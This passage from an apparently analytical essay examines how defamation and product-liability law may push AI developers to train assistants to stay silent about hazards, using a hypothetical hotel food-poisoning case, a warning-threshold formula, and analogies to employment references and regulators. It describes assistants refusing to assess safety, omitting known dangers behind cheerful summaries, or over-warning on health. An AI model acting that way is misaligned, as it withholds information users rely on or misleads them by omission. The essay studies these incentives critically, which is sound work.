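A refusal is the hardest response to sue over, because people rarely have a legal duty to volunteer information. A false assurance gives the traveller a recognised claim for negligent misrepresentation, which covers harm to someone who reasonably relies on false information that was given carelessly. The Restatement (Second) of Torts extends this claim to physical injuries. The traveller would have to show that the developer was careless and that she was reasonable to believe the answer. Warnings that the model can make mistakes, which helped OpenAI in *Walters*, would make both harder to prove.

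The cheerful summary of the pool falls in between. Under a long-standing rule about half-truths, a person who chooses to speak must include the facts needed to keep their statement from being misleading. If the traveller asked whether the hotel was safe and the assistant described its quiet street and attentive lifeguards, she could argue that the answer implied there was nothing worse to report. Her case would be weaker if she had only asked what the hotel was like. Courts have mostly applied the rule to deliberate deception and business deals, so applying it to a model's accidental omission would be new.

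The English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) concerned false reassurance about a third party. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference. The client then went into liquidation, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that a bank could be liable for a careless reference if it accepted responsibility for what it said. This bank had stated that it gave the reference "without responsibility", so the agency lost its case. AI developers publish similar disclaimers, but English statutes now stop businesses from excluding liability for negligently causing death or personal injury. A disclaimer would therefore help a developer more against a traveller who lost money than against one who was poisoned.

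A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot told a customer that he could get a discount, which the airline then refused to honour. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue from this case that companies should answer for their AI systems as they would for human staff. They accept that this might make AI doctors and lawyers unprofitable. However, Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to its own customer. A court may expect less of a general assistant, which describes thousands of businesses that its developer has never visited.

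A company can take on more responsibility by vouching for a product. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit contrasted the mushroom guide's publisher with *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which faced liability in an earlier case for a defective product that carried its seal. The magazine had examined the product and issued a limited warranty. An assistant that awarded hotels a "verified safe" badge would expose its developer to a similar claim.

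These rules discourage a developer from letting its model call a hotel safe, but give it little reason to have the model mention the outbreak. The developer's easiest response is to train the model to say it can't assess hotel safety. This protects the developer from claims of false accusation and false reassurance, but the traveller still doesn't learn about the outbreak.

### American rulings on whether a chatbot is a product

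Injured users could sue more easily if chatbots counted as products, because they could then argue that the design was defective. American law has traditionally defined products as tangible things. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) reports that American courts no longer rule out treating software as a product, but that few of the lawsuits against social media and chatbot companies have reached a final decision and many have settled.

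In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used an app for talking to AI characters. A federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The European Law Institute reports that a Los Angeles jury later found Meta and YouTube liable to a young user for the design of their platforms and for failure to warn. That case concerned social media, but it also shows that plaintiffs can win by challenging a product's design instead of particular words.

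The traveller could try the same approach. *Winter* would be an obstacle to a complaint that one answer left out one sentence. She might do better by alleging that the developer had rewarded its model for positive summaries, or had installed a filter that removed criticism of hotels. If the developer did so to avoid defamation suits, its records of that decision could help her prove that the design was defective. But she would first have to suspect that such a filter existed and persuade a court to let her look for it.

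Henderson and colleagues found many obstacles to suits over deaths as well as defamation, and they argued against both blanket immunity and broad liability for AI developers. Death and injury claims look less difficult now that *Garcia* has survived a motion to dismiss, but most claims over missed hazards remain difficult because the judge distinguished between design and expression.

### What the new EU directive covers

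The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 law that the EU court applied in *Krone*. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether users download it or access it online. According to the European Parliament's summary, the new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law, but a substantial modification, including one made through an update, makes a product count as new.

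Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The rules also cover free products that a company supplies commercially. A developer can't escape liability through its terms of service, and a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. Disclaimers should therefore protect developers less than they did in *Walters*.

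However, the directive also states that information is not a product, and that its rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. It doesn't specify whether a chatbot's answer is information or the result of software at work. The European Law Institute, an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, proposes an answer based on three variations of the horseradish case:

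1. A user posts the remedy with the wrong treatment time, and an AI system shows the post unchanged. The system's operator should have the same protection as a newspaper.
2. The system writes its own version of the remedy from several sources and gets the time wrong. Its developer may be liable.
3. Many posts give the correct time, but the system has mistakenly learned to show only the longest treatments. The developer may be liable here too, because the system's selection caused the injury.

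The hotel assistant resembles the system in the last variation. If it repeats the cheerful reviews and omits those that mention food poisoning, it has misled the traveller even if every sentence it repeats is accurate. Such selection is the most promising basis in European law for liability for a missed hazard, though no court has yet endorsed it.

The directive also excludes services, so the traveller would have to show that she was using a product. The European Law Institute compares the distinction to the difference between driving one's own car and taking a taxi. A person who chooses a chatbot, types in a question and judges the answer is using the software herself, so the chatbot is a product. If she visits a hotel-rating site that runs a chatbot in the background, the site is probably providing a service. The site might still be liable as the manufacturer of its own software, but the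 EU court has not decided whether that argument works when the software and the service are closely connected.

She would also have to show that the assistant was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety the public is entitled to expect. Being unhelpful is not enough. There is an exception for products whose purpose is to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, which can be defective because they fail to prevent it. This exception could cover an app that wrongly tells a woman not to worry about a cancerous mark on her skin, or a tool sold for checking food safety. It probably doesn't cover a general travel assistant. That gives developers a reason not to advertise their assistants as safety tools, even if the assistants are good at finding hazards.

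The directive also compensates individuals only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives the example of a chatbot that induces a user to harm himself. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a traveller could claim for food poisoning but not for the price of a room in a hotel that didn't exist. Google could face an injunction in Munich for wrongly linking a publisher to subscription traps. But if the traps had been real and its overview had missed them, customers who lost only money would have no claim under this directive.

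Even the poisoned traveller would find it difficult to prove causation, because the assistant's answer only influenced her choice of hotel and she would have to show that a warning would have changed that choice. Under the directive, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence once her claim looks plausible. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules will help her more with proving how the model works than with proving where she would otherwise have stayed.

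### Comparing the two exposures

Missed hazards create very different risks for a developer depending on whether the danger comes from another business or concerns the user's own health.

| | False accusation | Missed hazard at another business | Dangerous answer about health or self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue? | The person or company that the model accused | The injured user, if a court recognises a duty or a defective product | The injured user or the family; states can sue over misleading marketing |
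| How easily does the victim learn of the error? | Fairly easily, by searching their own name or hearing from customers | Rarely, because the answer doesn't show what it left out | Often, because the user or family can read the conversation |
| What must the victim prove about the cause? | That the statement harmed their reputation, though some laws presume this | That a warning would have changed their decision, and that the business caused the harm | That the answer caused the harm, and not the illness or the user's own decision alone |
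| How large is the loss? | Sometimes millions for a business | Usually modest for each user, but large in total if many users suffer | Up to death or permanent injury |
| What defences are available? | Truth, opinion, official-report privileges and, in the United States, lack of fault | No duty to warn, free speech, section 230, or that information is not a product | No duty to warn, free speech, or the user's own fault |

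The asymmetry is strongest for other companies' products and services. Suppose a false accusation costs one hotel €500,000, while a missed outbreak costs 500 guests €1,000 each. The total harm is the same, but the hotel has good reason to hire a lawyer and no single guest does. Suing together could be harder for the guests because each of them might have asked the assistant a different question and received a different answer.

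The asymmetry may reverse in medicine and self-harm, where the injury can be catastrophic, the conversation is available as evidence, and often no named party could sue if the model warned too readily. A developer that wanted to avoid lawsuits would train its model to recommend a doctor or a crisis line at the slightest sign of danger, and the model might end up exaggerating medical risks.

Some questions carry a risk of liability both for failing to warn and for defamation. A patient might ask whether a particular company's herbal supplement could be causing her chest pain. If the model dismisses the possibility, she could die, but if it wrongly blames the supplement, the manufacturer could sue. For a prescription drug, the model could usually cite the official list of side effects, so a warning would be much safer to give. Supplements often have no such list, and neither do individual clinics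 or therapists. The model could still tell her to seek urgent care and mention the supplement to the doctor, without claiming that the supplement caused the pain.

If lawsuits shape how developers train their models, we would expect those models to warn more readily about symptoms than about named clinics, supplements and hotels, even when the evidence is equally strong.

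## What economic theory predicts when one error costs the speaker more

If the developer of the hotel assistant cares only about its own costs, a short calculation gives the reporting threshold it will choose.

Let p be the probability, on the available evidence, that a hazard is real. Let D be the developer's expected cost from a false accusation, including legal fees, damages and bad publicity, and allowing for the chance that the hotel never complains. Let W be the developer's expected cost from a missed hazard, allowing for the much larger chance that the guest never learns what the assistant left out.

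If the assistant warns the traveller, the developer pays only when the kitchen turns out to be clean, so its expected cost is (1 − p)D. If the assistant says nothing, the developer pays only when the kitchen is contaminated, so its expected cost is pW. Warning is cheaper when (1 − p)D is less than pW, which is the same as

p > D / (D + W).

Society's threshold has the same form, but counts everyone's losses instead of the developer's. If F is the harm to a wrongly accused party and M is the harm to users who received no warning, a warning does more good than harm when

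p > F / (F + M).

In an invented example with D = 10 and W = 1, the developer's threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. With F = 1 and M = 4, society's threshold is 0.20. If the probability that the kitchen is contaminated is between those thresholds, say 0.5, the traveller should be told, but the developer loses money by telling her. Nobody has measured the real values, so the size of this gap is illustrative.

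A developer's threshold for issuing a warning depends on the ratio of what it pays for a false warning to what it pays for failing to warn of a real danger. A developer that paid for exactly half of the harm from each kind of error would choose the threshold that is best for society, because halving both costs leaves the ratio unchanged. Defamation liability makes a developer too quiet only if this ratio is higher than the ratio of the harms themselves. The modest cost of defamation suits so far therefore does not refute the hypothesis, because even a small cost can keep a model silent if the developer pays almost nothing for failing to warn.

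The formula predicts exaggeration when the ratio is reversed. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the developer's costs are D = 0.5 for a needless alarm and W = 20 for a missed heart attack. The developer's threshold for warning the user then falls to about 0.02. If society's threshold were still 0.20, the assistant would send to hospital many people who would have been better off at home.

### Why speakers drop true statements

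Legal writing on the chilling effect starts from the observation that true statements can be expensive too. The analysis so far has left this out by assuming that a true warning costs the developer nothing.

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) concerned $500,000 that an Alabama city commissioner had won from the newspaper over an advertisement. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the award was a thousand times the maximum fine under the state's criminal libel law, and that other officials had brought four more suits over the same advertisement. Alabama allowed truth as a defence, but the Court thought this inadequate because even critics who could prove a claim might fear the expense of doing so, and would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

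The formula can include this cost as T, the amount the developer expects to spend defending a true warning. The threshold becomes D / (D + W − T). With the earlier numbers and T = 0.5, it rises from 0.91 to 0.95. Once T reaches 1, the cost of a missed hazard, no probability is high enough to justify a warning. The developer would then keep its model silent even about an outbreak it was certain of, and legal fees alone could cause this even if every court reached the right verdict.

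In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, Schauer (1978) described the chilling effect as an act of deterrence and examined the role of uncertainty in it. Uncertainty matters a good deal for AI developers because no German court has ruled on a summary that quotes hotel reviews and attributes them. A developer that can't predict the ruling has to allow for an unfavorable one, which raises both D and T.

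The Court also explained why a speaker's private costs matter to the public. It cited an earlier case about a bookseller who faced criminal liability for obscene books whether or not he knew what was in them. Such a bookseller would stock only the books he had inspected, so his customers would lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones. Similarly, most of the harm falls on the traveller when a developer decides that hotel safety is too risky for its model to discuss.

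The Supreme Court's actual malice rule reduces critics' liability for honest mistakes, so they have less reason to keep quiet, but also less reason to check their facts.

### Liability can pay for checking

Bar-Gill and Hamdani (2002), in *Optimal Liability for Libel*, built their model around this side effect. They argue that courts and earlier scholars had looked at the decision to publish but ignored the decision about how much to verify first.

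In their example, a newspaper receives a tip about a politician's affair from a source who is right 70% of the time. It earns $50,000 from publishing, whether the story is true or false, and pays damages only if the story is false. Before deciding, it can hire an investigator for $10,000 or $20,000. The cheaper investigation settles the matter 60% of the time and the more expensive one 80% of the time. Otherwise the investigator's report is no more reliable than the original tip. The newspaper's most profitable policy depends on the damages it would have to pay:

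| Damages for a false story | Most profitable policy | Share of true tips published | Share of false tips published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $115,741 | Publish without checking | 100% | 100% |
| $115,741 to $238,095 | Spend $10,000 on checking | 88% | 28% |
| $238,095 to $357,143 | Spend $20,000 on checking | 94% | 14% |
| Above $357,143 | Publish nothing | 0% | 0% |

When damages rise past $238,095, the newspaper publishes fewer false stories and more true ones. A simple chilling-effect argument would not predict this, because it assumes the quality of the evidence is fixed. But when damages rise past $357,143, the newspaper drops the story altogether.

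The result also depends on whether the newspaper can check its tips. Without an investigator, it would publish every tip if damages were below $166,667 and none if they were higher. With one, it can face more than twice as much liability before it stops publishing. The missing inspection report matters in the hotel case for the same reason. A developer with access to inspection records could respond to the threat of a lawsuit by looking up the hotel, but one with only the reviews can do little except change its threshold.

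Bar-Gill and Hamdani conclude that no single level of damages can lead newspapers to make the right decision about both checking and publishing. Where checking is worthwhile, they would set damages equal to the public benefit of a true story instead of the harm to the person accused. In their model, the newspaper publishes 70% of the time with or without extra checking, so extra checking only replaces false stories with true ones. The public gains the benefit of each extra true story, and the newspaper saves the damages on each false story it avoids. Setting these two amounts equal makes the newspaper value checking as much as the public does.

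Where checking a story isn't worth the cost, Bar-Gill and Hamdani would set damages low or at zero if the story's expected benefit exceeds its harm, and high enough to prevent publication if it doesn't. A court would find this hard to apply to hotels because it would have to estimate how many guests a true warning would have protected. Bar-Gill and Hamdani themselves say their results do not translate directly into legal rules.

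Their model is also more optimistic than *Sullivan*, because they assume that courts can always establish afterwards whether a story was true, and they include no legal fees for true stories. In the notation above, T is zero. A realistic T would make the newspaper go silent at lower damages.

### A better detector or a stricter threshold

Signal detection theory separates two properties of any warning system: how well it distinguishes real hazards from harmless noise, and how much evidence it needs before it raises an alarm. A developer under pressure to reduce false accusations can change either.

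In the newspaper example, paying for the better investigation cuts the share of false tips published from 28% to 14% and raises the share of true tips published from 88% to 94%. The newspaper could also reach 14% by keeping the cheaper investigation and demanding stronger evidence, but it would then publish only about 75% of the true tips. This estimate uses the textbook assumption that the evidence for true and false tips follows two bell curves of equal width.

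A better detector also makes the developer's bias less important. Consider 100 hotels with similar complaints, half of which have contaminated kitchens. The assistant can't tell from the reviews which ones do, so p is 0.5 for every hotel. With D = 10, W = 1 and a threshold of 0.91, the assistant warns about none of them, and the developer loses 50 units from the 50 missed hazards.

Suppose the developer can buy inspection records that divide the hotels into two groups of 50. Each hotel has a 95% chance of being contaminated in one group and a 5% chance in the other. The assistant then warns about every hotel in the higher-risk group. On average, it falsely accuses 2.5 hotels, which costs 25 units, and misses 2.5 hazards, which costs 2.5 units. The total falls from 50 units to 27.5, so the developer would pay up to 22.5 units for the records. Travellers now hear about 95% of the contaminated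 hotels, although the developer hasn't changed its threshold for warning them.

This good outcome depends on W, the developer's cost for a missed hazard. If W were only 0.1 units, staying silent about all 100 hotels would cost 5 units. The threshold would be 0.99, so the assistant wouldn't mention even the suspicious group, and the inspection records would be worthless to the developer. Liability for false accusations improves accuracy only if the developer also has something to lose by staying silent, because otherwise silence is the cheapest way to avoid being sued.

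In Bar-Gill and Hamdani's model, a publisher is willing to pay an investigator because a newspaper that prints nothing has nothing to sell. An AI assistant can leave out a warning about food poisoning and still sell the rest of the answer, so their model probably makes liability look better for AI than it is. The model fits best where the warning is the product, as in a service that companies pay to vet their suppliers.

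Henderson and colleagues want the law to encourage specific technical investments that make models more trustworthy. The hotel calculation supports that aim, but it also suggests that penalties for false accusations won't be enough to achieve it.

### When liability makes warnings more believable

The threshold formula does not account for how the audience responds to accusations. If assistants accused hotels freely and at no risk, travellers would learn to disregard the accusations, and even a true warning would protect few people.

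Hemel (2019), in *Economic Perspectives on Free Speech*, compares the problem of telling true statements from false ones to the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. True statements usually cost more to produce than false ones, and if listeners can't tell them apart, speakers have less reason to produce true ones. One solution is a warranty. In the 1890s, the maker of a "smoke ball" promised £100 to anyone who used it as directed and still caught the flu, and an English court made the company pay. Hemel argues that defamation law turns every damaging statement into a similar promise, because a speaker who is wrong has to pay.

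Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, describe a "warming effect" in which defamation liability makes statements more credible, which may raise both the quality and the amount of speech. Liability also deters some true statements, so its net effect on the amount of speech is ambiguous. Hemel says he and Porat think the Supreme Court's limits on defamation liability may be counterproductive if the aim is to promote speech.

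Arbel and Mungan (2019) argue in *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law* that strict law deters some false statements but makes the remaining ones more harmful, because people are readier to believe them. Laboratory experiments reported in *The Credibility Effect* provide some support for the underlying idea. In those experiments, defamation law made people trust media reports more, and it also cast suspicion on innocent targets who chose not to sue.

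*Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences* presents a formal model in which speech becomes largely unreliable if defamation law is either lax or strict, because lax law fails to deter frivolous accusations and strict law deters truthful criticism. Under many conditions, the best law is somewhere between the two, and exactly where depends heavily on how well courts can tell true claims from false ones.

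If travellers become twice as likely to act on the hotel assistant's warnings, an innocent hotel loses about twice as many bookings from a false warning, and a true warning protects about twice as many guests. F and M both double, so society's threshold stays at 0.20. The developer's threshold may fall, but only if customers value believable warnings enough to raise W by more than the larger lawsuits raise D.

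Developers' disclaimers work against the warming effect. Disclaimers like the ones that helped OpenAI in *Walters* lower D by discouraging users from relying on the output, which also makes true warnings less useful. But Arbel and Mungan say that audiences don't need to know much law for liability to affect their trust, so the wording of a disclaimer may matter less than users' general impression that a large company vouches for the answer.

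Trust can also make silence misleading. A traveller who knows the assistant is careful may conclude that a hotel it doesn't criticise is safe. But with a reporting threshold of 0.91, the assistant would say nothing about a kitchen with a 90% chance of contamination.

### Warnings that cost the developer less

Suppose this attributed warning reduces D from 10 to 0.5, but 40% of guests ignore it because it is less forceful, so the developer still bears 40% of W when the hazard is real. With W = 1, the attributed warning costs the developer less than silence when 0.5(1 − p) + 0.4p is less than p, which happens once p exceeds about 0.45. The flat accusation becomes the cheapest option only above about 0.96. A profit-maximising developer would therefore keep its model silent below 0.45, have it report the complaints between 0.45 and 0.96, and let it accuse the hotel outright only when the evidence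 is nearly conclusive.

Under these assumptions, careful wording eliminates most of the harmful silence. The range in which a warning is worth giving but not in the speaker's interest shrinks from 0.20–0.91 to 0.20–0.45. The benefit would be smaller in England, where the repetition rule keeps D higher for attributed accusations.

Insurance can also lower the cost of a defamatory error to the developer. Abraham (2025), in *Free Speech, Breathing Space, and Liability Insurance*, argues that legal scholars have almost completely overlooked how liability insurance protects speech. A developer with full cover would pay a premium instead of an unpredictable judgment. But if the insurer raised the premium after each claim, or required a name filter as a condition of cover, much of the developer's original incentive to avoid defamation claims would return.

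The prediction also depends on how much a developer has to lose. Volokh (2018), in *What Cheap Speech Has Done*, observes that owners of the traditional press had assets that plaintiffs could pursue, so the risk of liability disciplined them, as did the market. A small company that offers a chatbot built on a freely available model may have almost nothing a court could seize. Its D is limited to what it owns, so it might choose a lower threshold than Google would. The theory therefore predicts the most silence from wealthy developers, unless the smaller company's owners fear that one lawsuit would end the business.

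### Customers who notice what is missing

Reputation and competition can raise W without any lawsuit. Hollander, in *The Economics of Libel Litigation*, assumes that people who buy information to make decisions will demand more of it when it is accurate, so a publisher with such customers has a commercial reason to run a risky story that is true. Hemel likewise treats reputation as an alternative to liability, and gives the example of readers who trust *Consumer Reports* for product information because it has so much to lose by getting facts wrong.

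If D stays at 10, W would have to rise from 1 to 40 to lower the developer's threshold to society's 0.20. Reputation alone probably wouldn't raise W that much. If attributed warnings cut D to 1, W would have to rise only to 4.

Reputation discourages developers from understating dangers only when customers discover the error, and a tour operator is better placed to do so than a tourist. An operator that uses an AI assistant to screen hotels and then refunds hundreds of sick guests can compare the assistant's summaries with its claims records and switch to a competitor. Published tests of missed hazards could give ordinary travellers similar information. The theory therefore predicts that models will be more forthright about dangers in products sold to businesses that bear the losses than in free consumer products, even when the same company makes both.

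Competition could also lead assistants to understate hazards more, because booking sites that depend on hotels may prefer an assistant that describes hotels favorably. That preference would lower the net cost to the developer of missing a hazard.

### One policy for millions of answers

Newspaper editors and employers decide on one story or reference at a time, while an AI developer sets a policy that governs millions of answers. This difference in scale strengthens the incentive to understate dangers in some ways and weakens it in others.

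A model that misreads a type of court record may repeat the error and falsely accuse hundreds of people, so the developer can't treat their lawsuits as independent risks that average out. A cautious company may therefore behave as if D were larger than the average cost of a single false accusation.

The theory is also more favourable to AI developers than to the press in one respect, because a developer can spread the cost of checking over many answers. Bar-Gill and Hamdani's newspaper has to pay its investigator again for every tip. If a developer spent $20 million on a system that compares damaging claims with their sources, and used it for ten million answers, development would cost $2 per answer, plus the cost of running the system. An AI company might therefore cheaply run checks that no newspaper could afford for a minor story.

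The effects of an overcautious threshold scale just as easily. When one editor drops a story about a hotel, another may still print it, because editors differ in nerve, money and evidence. If most travellers rely on two or three assistants whose developers received similar legal advice, a threshold of 0.91 could at once remove the same warning from nearly all the answers those travellers get.

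## How employers, regulators and the press behave under the same pressure

Former employers, product regulators and newspapers must decide how much to reveal about a named party when a false accusation may be expensive and saying nothing usually isn't. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, but these groups have been making such decisions for much longer.

### Employment references

A manager who tells another company that a former employee was violent risks a defamation suit. If the manager keeps quiet and the employee attacks someone in his next job, the victim usually has no claim against the manager. Verkerke writes in *Legal Regulation of Employment Reference Practices* that the employer giving the reference bears the risk of liability while the one receiving it gets all the benefit.

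Many companies have responded to the risk of defamation suits by confirming only job titles and dates of employment. The outplacement consultant James Challenger told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that few major companies still gave references, because "The legal department said they can't do it." The newspaper also reported that a man whose former supervisor had called him a "sociopath" had won nearly $2 million. *Opening the Channels of Communication Among Employers* (Oliver, 1999) cites a 1995 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management in which 63% of personnel managers refused to provide information about former employees for fear of ending up in court.

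SHRM surveyed 345 human resources professionals in 2004 and asked those who checked references how often they got adequate information. Burke and Schramm, in *Getting to Know the Candidate*, report these answers:

| Information requested | Always adequate | Sometimes | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of employment | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Eligibility for rehire | 23% | 60% | 17% |
| Job performance | 19% | 51% | 31% |
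| Reason for leaving | 12% | 55% | 33% |
| Violent or bizarre behaviour | 6% | 25% | 69% |

Former employers were least forthcoming about violence, which is both the most damaging accusation to make and the most dangerous information to withhold. The theory predicts this, although some of the employers may have had no violence to report. At a 2023 conference, the head of a background-screening company said that former employers still usually give only dates of employment and job title (SHRM, 2023).

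Fear of liability only partly explains why employers withhold references. In 1905 Missouri passed a law requiring companies to give departing workers a letter about their service, because employers' refusals to write one were keeping people out of work. Verkerke notes that such laws long predate employers' worries about defamation. Writing a reference takes time and mostly helps another business, so some employers would refuse even if nobody could sue them.

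Employers are more candid inside their own companies. Managers circulate damaging reports freely among themselves, even though in most American states a manager who sends one to a colleague can face a defamation claim just as if he had sent it to another company. Verkerke suggests that they need the information to run the business, and that current employees are less likely to sue than former ones. The law and the facts are the same in both settings, so the difference in candour must come from what the speaker gains and how likely a lawsuit is.

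### Praise that conceals a danger

An employer who wants to avoid trouble can write a warm reference letter that leaves out anything bad about the employee. An AI assistant does something similar when it describes a hotel's pool without mentioning that the hotel is contaminated. The leading American case on such letters is the California Supreme Court's *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997).

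Officials from three school districts wrote recommendations for Robert Gadams, a school administrator. According to the complaint, they all knew he had been accused of sexual misconduct with students, and two of the districts had pushed him to resign over the accusations. One letter described his "genuine concern" for students, and another recommended him "without reservation". A fourth district hired him as vice principal of a middle school, where he allegedly molested a 13-year-old girl in his office in 1992.

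The girl sued the districts that had recommended Gadams. They replied that their letters neither discussed nor denied the accusations, and that no reasonable reader expects a recommendation to contain the whole truth. The court disagreed, holding that their unreserved praise strongly implied that he was safe around female students. The letters were therefore misleading half-truths if the allegations were true, which the court had to assume at this early stage.

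The girl had never seen the letters, but the court didn't require her to have relied on them. It was enough that the new school had relied on them and that she was physically hurt as a result. The court thought the interest in open communication between employers should prevail where nobody faces a risk of physical injury.

But the judges also said the districts could have avoided liability by disclosing everything, or by writing a "no comment" letter that confirmed only dates and basic details. Full disclosure would have exposed them to a defamation suit by Gadams, so the ruling discouraged cautious employers from praising dangerous people without giving them a reason to warn anyone.

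Loveland, Jasperson and colleagues describe a Florida shooting in *ADR Encourages Accurate and Timely Employment References in an Increasingly Violent Workplace*. Paul Calden threatened to kill colleagues at the insurer Allstate and brought a pistol to the office. Allstate fired him, then gave another insurer a letter stating that he had resigned voluntarily in a restructuring. The second company hired him and later dismissed him, and he came back and shot five of his former supervisors. Allstate settled with the survivors and the victims' families. It would probably have avoided the lawsuit if it had followed its own policy of giving no references.

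A Michigan nursing home gave an employee 24 disciplinary warnings, some for violence. He later killed a colleague at another job. Oliver recounts that a court held the nursing home had no duty to disclose his record. The new employer had never called the nursing home, which admitted that it would have given only limited details, such as his dates of employment.

The California court also mentioned an earlier case about a motel. In *Yanase v. Automobile Club* (1989), a California appeals court rejected a claim for negligent misrepresentation against the publisher of a tour book that endorsed a motel's accommodation, because the book had made no positive assertion about the safety of the neighbourhood. An AI developer could rely on *Yanase* if its assistant had praised only a hotel's rooms, but an unreserved recommendation made after retrieving dozens of reports of food poisoning would look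 more like *Randi W.*

### Whether employers were right to be afraid

Paetzold and Willborn argued in 1992 that employers had little to fear. Oliver reports that they found 118 employment-related defamation cases in state and federal courts, only 12 of which involved references. (Her text dates these cases to 1985–1990, but her footnote gives only 1990.) They also found that plaintiffs seldom won and that awards had shrunk over time. On this account, a few famous verdicts frightened employers more than the danger warranted. One was a $1.9 million award in Texas, probably in the "sociopath" case that the Los Angeles newspaper described.

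By contrast, Loveland and colleagues cite a textbook's count of more than 10,000 suits over references since 1983, in which the former employee won 70% of the time and received over $500,000 on average. The win rate and average award probably describe only the small share of cases that reached a verdict, since applying them to every suit would mean employers owed about $3.5 billion. The 10,000 may also include many claims that never appeared in published court decisions.

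Verkerke doubts that employers' win rate in court shows how much risk defamation law poses to them. Employers settle the claims they might lose and fight the ones they expect to win, so a high win rate at trial may only reflect which claims they chose to fight. The same caution applies to the early AI cases, because OpenAI's victory in Georgia is public while the terms of Starbuck's settlement with Meta are not.

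Employers also have to pay for their defence when they win. Loveland and colleagues put the cost of a successful defence between $20,000 for the simplest cases and $80,000 or more for those that go to trial. If, for example, one candid reference in a thousand led to a $20,000 defence, each reference would cost the employer $20 on average. That isn't much, but the employer earns nothing by giving a reference, so it may stay silent even when it estimates the risk accurately. So even if Paetzold and Willborn are right that employers overestimated their legal risk, they may be wrong that silence was irrational.

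Paetzold and Willborn argue that candid employers gain something, because good workers will prefer a company whose praise is credible. Verkerke thinks this is unrealistic, since applicants rarely know how a company handles references. An AI developer may find it easier to build a reputation for candour than an employer would, because its customers can see some of its product's answers.

### What happened after states granted immunity

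If fear of liability keeps employers silent about former employees, removing the liability should end the silence. Colorado and Florida were the first American states to try this, in the early 1990s. By September 2006, 40 states had passed laws protecting employers who give references in good faith, according to *Is A Job Reference Really a Reference?* (Elder and Gerdes, 2007). Under a typical law, a former employee who sues has to prove actual malice. Twelve states required "clear and convincing evidence" of this, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases.

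Elder and Gerdes found no conclusive evidence that job reference immunity laws had made employers more willing to talk. *Job Reference Immunity Statutes: Prevalent but Irrelevant* (Cooper, 2001) likewise concluded that "no comment" policies remained standard practice.

SHRM's surveys are only roughly consistent with this. In 1995, 11% of personnel managers thought they received adequate information about violent or bizarre behaviour. In 2004, when 38 states had immunity laws, 6% of those who asked about such behaviour always got an adequate answer and another 25% sometimes did. The questions differ too much to show a decline, but the results show no sign of improvement.

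Elder and Gerdes reviewed the statutes, court decisions and earlier commentary, which does not prove that immunity has no effect. Because the states passed their immunity laws at different times, a researcher could have compared references in early and late adopters before and after each change. Elder and Gerdes also cite some evidence that managers exchange information informally despite their lawyers' advice, which a survey of official policies would miss.

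There are good reasons why the laws might have disappointed. Courts already gave employers a qualified privilege, which protects honest statements to someone with a legitimate interest in hearing them. Most of the new laws only wrote this privilege into statute, and Verkerke expected in 1998 that they would change little. Employers also still had to pay for their own defence, and some may never have heard of the laws. However, Elder and Gerdes report Cooper's finding that the statutes seemed to help employers end cases before trial, so the laws may have reduced employers' costs without changing their habits.

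Arizona and Ohio went further and made the loser pay the winner's legal fees. This should reassure employers, but Elder and Gerdes point out that few former employees could afford to pay, and that the threat might also deter people with good claims.

Verkerke's deeper objection to weakening defamation law was that employers would take less care, and their mistakes would shut capable people out of work. An employer loses nothing by giving a false bad reference, and the company that receives one usually rejects the applicant, so nobody discovers the error. He preferred narrower reforms, such as reporting systems for occupations where a hiring mistake could be catastrophic. A public register of confirmed misconduct gives the next employer better evidence than immunity does, because immunity only makes it legally safer to pass on weak evidence.

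### A regulator that must consult the manufacturer

Federal law protects the US Consumer Product Safety Commission from libel damages, but Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 makes it harder for the agency to name a company. The agency must generally notify a manufacturer before publishing information that would identify it. It must also consider the company's comments and take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and the disclosure fair. If the company still objects, it can ask a court to block publication.

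Companies must report serious hazards in their own products to the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission. Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, the agency usually has to keep these reports confidential until it agrees on a remedy with the company or starts a case against the company. It can disclose them sooner if it formally finds that public health and safety require it. Section 6(b) imposes no penalty on the agency for warning the public too late.

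The section does address a real problem. In 1973 the agency mistakenly listed toys made by Marlin Toy Products, a small Wisconsin company, as banned even though Marlin had already fixed them. The company lost much of its Christmas business. A regulator's false accusation can do more damage than a newspaper's because people have more reason to believe it.

The Rock 'n Play, an inclined baby sleeper that Fisher-Price introduced in 2009, shows how a regulator can err by not naming a dangerous product. In May 2018 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission warned parents about deaths in inclined sleepers but named no brand. On 5 April 2019 it and Fisher-Price issued a joint warning that named the Rock 'n Play and cited ten deaths since 2015 among babies at least three months old who had rolled over while unrestrained.

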